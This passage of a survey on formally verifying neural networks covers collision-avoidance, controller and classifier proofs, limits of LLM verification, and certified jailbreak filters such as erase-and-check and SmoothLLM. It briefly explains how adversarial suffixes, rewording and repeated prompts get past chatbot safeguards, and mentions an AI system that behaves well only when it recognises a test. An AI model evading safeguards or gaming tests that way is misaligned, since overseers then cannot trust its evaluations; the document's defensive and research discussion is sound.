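| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 in 176 million | proved for 1 | 5.4 hours |
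| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 0.05% | proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | all of it | undecided for 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0.1% | false for 1 | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right turn: strong left turn | 1 in 32 million | proved for 1 | 28 hours |
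| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 0.003% | proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

Property 3 shows how exact such a statement has to be. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score for any combination of readings within certain ranges. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Its heading is directly opposite the aircraft's or up to 2.4 degrees to one side of that. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The mirror image of the encounter, with the intruder's heading slightly to the other side, would need a separate proof.

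Reluplex proved 130 of 171 network-property pairs, refuted 36 and left five undecided. Most of the refutations were of property 2, but the developers decided that the property was wrong and the networks were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real fault, a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations. The developers planned to fix it by retraining.

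At first, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition repeats the same ten properties in 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds.

Checking the properties faster does not make them cover more of the input space. For the network that applies when the aircraft are at the same altitude and the previous advice was "clear of conflict", all the proved properties together cover at most about 0.07% of the input space. Volume is a crude measure, since properties 3 and 5 target the most dangerous situations. But only one of the ten properties covers a whole input space, and Reluplex could not decide whether it holds.

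### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

A property of one network concerns a single piece of advice, not how the aircraft moves afterwards or what the next network will advise a second later. Property 3 does not specify the direction of the turn. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, it also applies too late to help, because they approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move an aircraft only a little over 20 feet sideways in that time.

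To prove that two aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to follow the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the flight path and the new position becomes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the full operating range. They made the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near-collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

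The method rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a program can run the network on each one instead of analysing its layers. The program starts from every possible near-collision and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision. A normal encounter can end in a near-collision if and only if one of these backward paths reaches a distance beyond the system's operating range.

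The program had 1,267,200 groups of near-collisions to check, and it usually found an unsafe path within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its way when the network commanded a turn back into the intruder's path.

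The researchers obtained a proof after restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the researchers found a near-collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

The proof applies only to the version with rounded readings, and it checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second come 2,200 feet closer between checks, while the danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so the proof could miss a near-collision. Bak and Tran point out that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but would enlarge the sets of states it has to track.

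Even so, the backward search found failures that random testing would almost certainly have missed. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number that earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. Across 150 million such simulations, no unsafe case had the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964.1 feet per second.

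Another approach uses a verifier to check the network against a set of actions already proved safe, instead of following the flight path through time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for vertical collision avoidance, where the advice is to climb or descend. Earlier work had proved that the actions in the set are safe for as long as the encounter lasts.

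For example, a car travelling towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It can keep its speed for another second only if the gap is at least 60 metres, because that leaves 40 metres for braking. A controller that brakes whenever the gap is less than 60 metres never hits the obstacle, however long the drive. The verifier only has to show that the network brakes in those states, which is a property of a single decision.

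### A network with a list of its mistakes

Christensen and colleagues train networks to reproduce the original collision-avoidance table. Because the table is finite, they can run the networks on every entry and store the original answers for the entries the networks get wrong in a small separate table. The combined system, which they call a Safety Net, uses the stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise.

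The researchers built their compressed tables for HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems that resemble early versions of the horizontal and vertical parts of ACAS X. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and VCAS has nine with about 4 million each. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the data right, and storing the exceptions raised this to 100%. The complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

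This is an unusual case in which high accuracy leads directly to a guarantee, because every mistake is known. The researchers break a basic rule of machine learning by testing on the training data, which they can do here because it contains every grid point on which the network could fail.

But real readings usually fall between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. For an earlier Safety Net, other researchers proved agreement over whole boxes of readings between the table's values, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the table's advice is safe. HCAS keeps both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS X specifications have up to 10,000 times as many states.

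### A lifetime estimator with hundreds of readings

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, contributed three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical component will last. Each takes a series of sensor measurements from a flight and returns one number, the remaining useful life. With these estimates, airlines could replace parts when they wear out instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could see a component's condition during a flight.

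With 400 to 800 inputs, nobody can state a property for each combination of readings. Collins therefore proposed three kinds of property, which Ladner and colleagues describe:

- For robustness, between 2 and 16 readings around a test example may change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay within limits.
- For monotonicity, a shift of 5% to 20% in certain readings must move the estimate in the expected direction. Stronger vibration in a bearing, for instance, should not lengthen its estimated life.
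- An "if-then" property requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the readings lie in other given ranges.

The first two properties are local. If 16 of 400 readings vary and the other 384 are fixed, the proof covers zero volume of the input space. A network that always returned 1,000 hours would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never move in the wrong direction. The if-then properties can rule out such a network, but only if an engineer knows the correct range.

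### A controller with a region of stability

Engineers want to know which starting states a controller will always recover from when it keeps a drone level or a robot upright. A proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V, the system must approach the target.

Suppose a device's distance x from its target grows by 20% each second unless something pushes it back. A small network supplies a push of 0.7x towards the target, but the motor can deliver no more than 0.5. Let V be the distance |x|. From x = 2, the next position is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, so V falls. From x = 3, it is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, so V rises and the device never returns. At V = 2.5, the strongest push exactly cancels the drift, so the region of stability is every position with V below 2.5.

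With several state variables, a state near the corner of a box can leave the box even while V falls, and the proof may not hold outside it. Engineers therefore use a region of the form V < c that fits inside the box. A state can't leave this region, because leaving would require V to rise.

A verifier can't easily prove a strict decrease close to the target, where V is almost zero before and after the step. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance. Their example program checks that

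V(next state) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001.

This means V(next state) is less than 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001. As long as the state stays in the verified region, V shrinks by almost 10% per step until it is close to 0.00001, then remains near or below that value. Starting from V = 1, it falls below 0.00002 within 110 steps. The proof guarantees that the system ends up very close to the target, though not necessarily exactly on it, which is enough for most machines.

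The competition's version concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The network takes the drone's six state variables as inputs and has only 275 parameters. Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so a proof for the whole region would need rings that cover it without gaps. A second small network, trained to approximate the drone's physics, replaces the equations of motion. The proof applies to that approximation, so someone has to show separately that a real drone behaves closely enough like it.

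Another test set, cersyve, does cover every state within stated bounds. In each of its nine control tasks, which have two to six state variables, a small network marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe meets the safety limits, and that the controller always moves the system from one such state to another. If both hold, a system that starts in a state marked safe stays within the limits for any length of time.

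### Security classifiers and database estimators

An attacker trying to get malware or spam past a filter does not have to keep the changes small, so a property that holds for all inputs is more useful than one that holds only within a radius around known examples. One such property is monotonicity, which requires that adding a suspicious feature never lowers the suspicion score.

This is fairly easy to prove for ensembles of decision trees. Suppose a spam filter adds the scores of two trees. The first gives a message 0.6 if it has more than 5 links and 0.2 otherwise. The second gives 0.3 for more than 20 links and 0.4 otherwise. A message with 20 links scores 1.0, but with one more link it scores 0.9, so a spammer can gain by adding a link. Raising the second tree's 0.3 to 0.4 fixes this. If no tree's score falls as the number of links grows, the total can't fall either, for any message.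 A program can check one tree at a time by comparing its leaves. The proof doesn't rule out evasion by removing links, and it doesn't show that the filter catches much spam.

Malware networks in the 2026 competition are larger, with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters. The competition includes 150 instances for three such networks, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the properties when they published their report.

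The competition also checks monotonicity in networks that help run databases. Before a database runs a search, one kind of network estimates how many records will match, and a broader search should never produce a lower estimate. Other networks predict where a record is stored, and the property for these limits the prediction error over a range of keys. Because these networks have only one input, an engineer can cover every key with adjacent ranges.

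One of these test networks has 37 million parameters, so even a large network can be verified if the question about it is simple enough. But the researchers had to adapt the original systems. A learned index normally uses one network to choose among several others. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the researchers trained a single larger network instead.

### A camera that moves a hundredth of a millimetre

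The MetaRoom test set is closer to what a robot's camera sees. Its networks assign one of 20 labels to an indoor object in a colour image of 32 by 56 pixels. The perturbation is a camera movement, which is more realistic than changing each pixel independently. A program uses detailed three-dimensional maps of the rooms to calculate what the camera would see from a slightly different position.

The permitted camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis or 0.00025 degrees around another. If the camera's view were 56 degrees wide, each column of pixels would cover about one degree, 4,000 times the permitted rotation. If each proof covered a hundredth of a millimetre in both directions, it would take 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of movement along a single line, for one object in one room.

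The ranges are tiny partly because of how the problem is encoded for the verifier. A program finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier has to consider every combination of values between those limits. A movement with one degree of freedom becomes a box with 5,376 independent ranges, and no camera position could produce most of the images in that box. At the edge of a chair, for example, a pixel may also change suddenly from the chair's colour to that of the wall behind it, which makes its range very wide.

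Other researchers avoid the pixel ranges by adding a network that generates the images. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak created a competition test set for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. They based the test set on earlier work that joins the controller to an image generator. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then examine the combined network over ranges of those inputs, much as it would for ACAS Xu.

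The proof covers a meaningful set of situations, but only for images the generator can produce. If its training images contained no snow or glare, the proof probably doesn't cover a taxiway in those conditions, and a real photograph of an ordinary taxiway may also differ from anything the generator produces. The generator is a learned model, and nobody has proved that it can produce every view the camera might capture.

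### Writing down what a pedestrian is

The collision-avoidance networks, the drone controller and the safety certificates all have few inputs, and most are small. Their inputs are physical quantities such as distances and speeds, so an engineer can describe dangerous situations as ranges of numbers. The right answer comes from outside the network, such as from a reference table, a law of physics or the definition of a safe distance. Similarly, another competition test set checks whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within stated limits on voltage, line load and generator output, although some of its networks have hundreds of inputs.

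The property "the network recognises a pedestrian" has no such description. A single pixel value gives almost no information about whether a person is present. If someone takes one step to the left, thousands of values change, while a life-size photograph on the side of a bus may produce nearly the same values as a real person. No list of ranges separates the two. A program that correctly decided whether any possible image shows a pedestrian could serve as the specification, but it would already be the perfect pedestrian detector that the developers were trying to build.

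People can label images, but each label defines the right answer only for that image. Labelers may also disagree about a person almost hidden behind a parked car, or about when a distant figure becomes too small to count. These cases matter in driving, and developers have to settle them before anyone can prove that a model handles them correctly.

The competition includes a small version of YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, that proposes 845 boxes for each image. The property to be verified holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after a limited change to the pixels. This would be a useful guarantee against missed objects, but it allows any number of boxes around objects that don't exist, so a car with a verified detector could still brake hard for nothing.

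Engineers can also leave the camera out of the proof and state what they assume about it. Suppose a detector reports the distance to every pedestrian at least once every half second, with an error of at most half a metre. The car from the earlier example needs 40 metres to stop and travels up to 10 metres between reports. If it brakes whenever a reported distance is below 50.5 metres, it stops in time for anyone standing still. This is easy to prove, but the engineers have only measurements to support the assumption that the detector never misses a pedestrian for more than half a second.

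## Guarantees for large language models

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes an answer by predicting one token at a time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) states that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model of this kind. Its main experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, while current chatbots have billions.

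### Why the image methods carry over badly

Besides their size, large language models are hard to certify because text has no equivalent of the distance that guarantees for images rely on. If no colour value in an image changes by more than 8/255, the picture almost always still shows the same thing. In text, changing one word can turn "take two tablets a day" into the dangerous "take ten tablets a day", while "the daily dose is two tablets" changes most of the words and keeps the meaning.

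Researchers often limit the guarantee to synonym substitutions. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6^20 versions, or about 4 × 10^15, so a verifier can't try them all. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a model. At each position, Ladner and Althoff take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of a word and all its synonyms. These regions cover every combination of synonyms at once, but they also contain points between words that no text can produce, and a proof has to hold for those too.

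Long answers also make robustness harder to prove. An image classifier returns one of a few labels, whereas a 500-token answer from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens could be any of about 10^2,350 texts. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a verifier could prove, for 99% of tokens, that a small change to the prompt would not change the model's choice. If its failures were independent, it could prove this for every token of a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time.

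Even a perfect verifier would need a precisely defined property to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmless", just as nobody has one for "shows a pedestrian". Whether a text is harmless can depend on who reads it. For example, someone could use a list of household chemicals that give off poisonous gas when mixed either to avoid making the gas or to make it deliberately.

The guarantees that do exist cover much less than the behaviour of a chatbot:

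| Guarantee | Model | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds through a transformer | GPT-2, 124 to 355 million parameters | Attention or output stays stable when embeddings change | Changes smaller than one word, or one layer at a time |
| Verified sentence classifier | about 4,000 parameters | Same label over a box of embeddings | The box may not match the meaning |
| Certified prompt filter | a chatbot of any size | A harmful prompt stays blocked after an attacker adds a few tokens | Depends on the filter, and no protection against rewording |
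| Statistical limit | any size | Rate of bad answers over a stated mix of prompts | Does not cover prompts that an attacker chooses |
| Compact proof | one-layer transformer | Lower limit on accuracy over all inputs | Toy tasks |

### Bounds through a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain operations that verifiers for ReLU networks do not have to handle. In attention, a transformer compares tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. Both factors depend on the input, so bounds on their product are often loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x·x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives −1 to 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, single out these products as a reason transformers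 are hard to verify. They also warn that loose approximations cause frequent false alarms. Their method is more precise on most tasks but slower.

A step called softmax then uses exponentials and division to turn the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) points out that linear arithmetic can't exactly represent softmax or LayerNorm, a step that rescales the values inside the network. The exact methods for ReLU networks therefore don't apply, and a verifier has to use bounds, which may fail to prove a property even when it is true.

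*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by using the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.6, between 0.3 and 0.45, and between 0.2 and 0.3. The first and third add up to at least 0.65, so the second can't exceed 0.35 and is always at least 0.1 less than the first. The ranges alone would allow the first and second to be equal.

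The researchers applied this to attention heads in GPT-2, the units that determine how much weight each token gives to the others. Earlier work had identified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated words. When every embedding value could change by 0.0005, the token given the most weight provably stayed the same on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. At 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads. Ordinary inspection of single prompts had not shown this difference.

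However, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no prompt that an attacker could type except the original. They also tested a more meaningful region, formed by joining five paraphrases of a sentence, on BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. Over three such sets, one head's top token provably stayed the same in 43% to 57% of cases, and another's in 0% to 57%.

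Beyond the first layer, their method approximates the network by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. They estimate this allowance by sampling and multiply it by 1.5 or 2 to be safe. The researchers call the results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but the results are not strict proofs because sampling can miss the largest error. A strict allowance exists but is far too loose. On a small test transformer, the sampled value was at most 1.33% of the strict one. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%.

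Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, over regions built from the model's internal values for real synonyms. For the simpler stand-in networks that researchers use to explain what a layer does, they prove bounds on how far a stand-in's output can differ from what it is meant to copy. Training one stand-in on these bounds reduced them by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20.

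GPT-2 itself may be the reason. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of tests. In those cases the stability property is false, so no verifier could prove it. It is unclear how many of the changes are mistakes, because a different word can rightly call for a different continuation.

Ladner and Althoff propose covering a whole model by chaining proofs for its blocks of layers. The proofs combine into one if every output that one block can produce lies inside the region verified for the next. For the GPT-2 stand-in at layer 6, the regions they can verify are about five times too small for this.

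### A verified classifier behind an unverified model

The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, are small enough to avoid the problem of size. An existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding, which a program shortens to 30 numbers. The classifier then uses these numbers to decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a machine. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around the shortened embeddings of a sentence and some rewordings of it.

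A proof of this property doesn't cover the much larger model that computes the embeddings. Another rewording may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. Marco Casadio and his co-authors call this mismatch the embedding gap in *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness*. A larger box includes more paraphrases but also more unrelated sentences, and it makes the proof harder. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) instead applies formal bounds to the language model itself, to check whether synonyms can change the classification of toxic text or whether gendered words can change an output.

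### Filters for harmful prompts

In 2023 Aounon Kumar and others proposed erase-and-check, a filter that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. It defends against attacks that add a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request to get the chatbot to answer it. The filter runs a safety classifier on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. If the classifier flags any of these versions, the filter blocks the prompt.

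The proof resembles the one for masking a sticker on a picture. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the attack fails if the classifier flags the original. With the language model Llama 2 as the classifier, erase-and-check provably caught 92% of the harmful test prompts and let through 94% of the safe ones. Checking 21 versions of each safe prompt raises the chance of a false alarm.

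Certified defences of this kind scale poorly, as Ladner and Althoff remark. If the attacker can insert three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the filter has to examine 166,751 versions. With 20 tokens, the number exceeds 10^20. The certificate does not cover reworded requests, and it depends on a learned classifier that may miss new kinds of harmful request. Erase-and-check also guarantees nothing about the model's answers, because it is a defence around the model.

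Smoothing also has versions for text. Suppose a program classifies many copies of a text, each with a random 90% of its words hidden, and picks the label with the most votes. If an attacker has replaced five words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is 0.9^5, or 59%. The attack doesn't affect those copies, so it can change at most 41% of the votes. A label with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54% and still wins. Jiehang Zeng and others used random masking in 2021 to certify more than half of the texts in a news-topic dataset against any five changed words. For film reviews, the figure was two words. Reviews are harder to classify with most words hidden because the verdict can depend on a single word such as "not", while a topic is often recognisable from a tenth of the words.

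SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence by Alexander Robey and others, protects chatbots by randomly changing characters in several copies of a prompt. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. Some known attacks behave this way, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

### Limits on the rate of bad answers

Statistics can give a guarantee for a model of any size, including one that outsiders can only query. A tester draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, collects the answers and counts the bad ones. If n independent answers contain no bad ones, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below

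1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

With 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. In 2024 Isha Chaudhary and others used confidence intervals to certify how often language models gave biased answers to prompts drawn from stated distributions, such as questions with random prefixes.

The limit may still be too high. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with ten million conversations a day could give 10,000 bad answers a day. Reducing the limit to one in a million requires testing three million prompts and finding no bad answers. The limit also depends on how well bad answers are recognised. If the people or programs checking for them miss a fifth, the 0.1% limit rises to 0.125%.

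More seriously, real users may send different prompts, and attackers search for the worst ones. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might never appear in a random sample of three million, but an attacker needs to find it only once and can then share it. Attackers can also repeat a prompt. If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a certain prompt badly each time, sending that prompt 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one bad answer.

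### Proofs from understanding a small transformer

Someone who understands how a network solves its task may be able to write a much shorter proof than a general verifier would find. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and others tried this on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

If the input is four numbers, each from 0 to 63, running the network on all 64^4 sequences, nearly 17 million, would give its exact accuracy. But because the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can instead work through combinations of three numbers at a time, or 262,144 cases, and assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. This gives a lower limit on accuracy. With ten numbers there are more than 10^18 sequences, so the shortcut becomes much more valuable.

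The method also tests explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case limit on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the limit is loose or takes longer to compute.

The main obstacle is what Gross's group calls structureless errors. Part of a trained network looks like noise that no explanation covers, so the proof must assume that this noise does as much damage as possible at every step. The assumed damage adds up even in a one-layer network. The networks the group studied also lacked LayerNorm and the non-attention layers that language models use. The group could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying.

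Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and others applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. There are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so anyone could measure a network's accuracy by running it on all of them, and the proof is valuable because it checks the explanation of how the network works.

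*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a proof at the scale of GPT-2, but only for the task of closing quotations. The proof applies to a circuit that the researchers built rather than the mechanism GPT-2 learned, which remains in the model alongside it. It covers a specified set of prompts and compares only certain candidate tokens. The paper reports a counterexample outside that set of prompts.

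### Checking the answer instead of the model

A proof about a model covers answers the model has not yet given, while a check on an output covers only that answer but requires no knowledge of the model that produced it. For example, Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to help write machine-checked proofs in Lean. A wrong step would fail the check, so readers don't have to trust the AI tools that helped write the proofs.

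In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the computer scientist David Dalrymple describes code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program checks. He argues that such a check is harder for an AI model to cheat on than a set of tests, because the proof must cover every case.

People still have to choose the right statement to prove. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This takes one more line for a sorting program, but a specification for a hospital's records system could run to many pages, and people would have to check that it contains the right requirements.

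For mathematics and code with a good specification, checking the output can replace verifying the model. There is no formal standard for checking advice on chest pain or a long conversation with a distressed person, so this approach doesn't work for them. Checking outputs also can't guarantee that the model will ever produce an acceptable answer. And if a model can send messages or change files while it writes a program, a proof about the finished program doesn't cover those actions.

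The same idea can apply to physical actions. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded data to compute which states a robot controlled by a language model could reach, so that unsafe movements can be ruled out. This method doesn't require analysing the language model's layers, but the recorded data must represent how the robot really moves.

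Cryptographers offer a different kind of proof, which shows only that a computation took place as claimed. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which can prove in under 25 seconds that an output came from GPT-2. A customer then needn't trust the company that ran the model, but the proof doesn't show whether the output is true.

### Guaranteed safe AI

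In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, a framework that would extend such checks to AI systems that act in the physical world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

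For a power grid, the world model would contain the equations for voltage and current, along with ranges for demand and weather. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout in the next hour to one in a million. An AI system could propose a way to run the grid, and the operators would use it only if it came with a valid certificate. Otherwise, a simpler controller would keep running the grid.

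This proposal is attractive because nobody has to understand or trust the AI system that makes the plan. Testing can miss a rare failure, and a capable system might behave well only when it recognises a test. A certificate covers both problems to the extent that the world model is accurate. Certificates can also be very hard to find but easy to check, like the Lyapunov functions used for controllers, so AI systems could search for them. People would concentrate on the world model and the specification, which they can read and argue about, instead of billions of parameters they can't interpret.

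Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols, while the physical world has no complete set of symbolic rules. Nobody can write down all the rules of biology, for example, and prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people. Even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular human body. The data would also go out of date, so any guarantee about physical equipment would require continuing inspections. Dickson doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help against major threats from AI.

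Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete if it represents its own uncertainty. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The models could also include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. While a system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model and warn of differences. As for whether AI can help in time, she argues that AI agents already write software faster than people can check it, and wants to use them to produce proofs on a similar scale. She accepts that trust would then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people would have to examine carefully.

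These replies are convincing for a power grid, where engineers already rely on models, measured tolerances and safety margins. They are much weaker for the threats that worry Dickson most. A margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty about a new DNA sequence's effects would include a disaster, so the verifier would have to reject the sequence even if it was harmless. Monitoring doesn't help much either if the first unexpected observation is an outbreak.

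### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid.

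By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled a competition for a team that would have developed specialised AI models for the programme. Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the competition went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of the physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers no protection if people can use the model without it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

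ARIA now lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is still taking applications for awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

Software is a better subject for proofs than a power grid or a supply of medicines, because a program is already written in an exact language. The new focus therefore avoids much of Dickson's criticism, although ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change. The new focus does less to address the original problem of making advanced AI systems themselves safe. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported on an interview with *The Guardian* in which Dalrymple, now the programme's technical advisor, said the science needed to make such systems reliable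 was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best option was to control and reduce the harm.

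## Accurate models under changed conditions and in service

If proofs about large models won't arrive in time, people who want to use these models now have to rely on measured performance, which has a mixed record. Several models with excellent test scores failed once the data, the hospital or the opponent changed, and existing certificates would have prevented almost none of those failures. But Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 270 million miles with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, apparently without any formal proof about their networks.

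### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new test sets contained 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

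| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a widely used network | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse, and the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Chance can't explain the drop on ImageNet, because it moves a score on 10,000 pictures by about one percentage point at most.

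The newest models gained most on the new pictures, the opposite of what would be expected if researchers had tuned their models to the original test pictures over many years. Each extra point on the original test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Small differences in how people selected the pictures therefore lowered accuracy by 11 points, even though careful researchers had tried to avoid such differences.

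The old test set was thus useful for choosing the right model, but the error rate measured on it was wrong. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller and others, later extended the finding about model choice. It reported a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training set.

That correlation does not show whether success under one kind of shift predicts success under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compares their results across several shifted test sets, after removing the effect of accuracy on familiar data, and finds no clear trend for the open model OLMo2. Developers should therefore be careful about using a model's performance on one unfamiliar dataset to predict its performance on another.

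A robustness certificate would not have prevented the ImageNet drop, because it covers only images within a small radius of the certified one, and a photograph of a different dog lies far outside that radius. Certifying the new images as they arrived would have shown only that many of the wrong answers would stay the same under small changes to the image.

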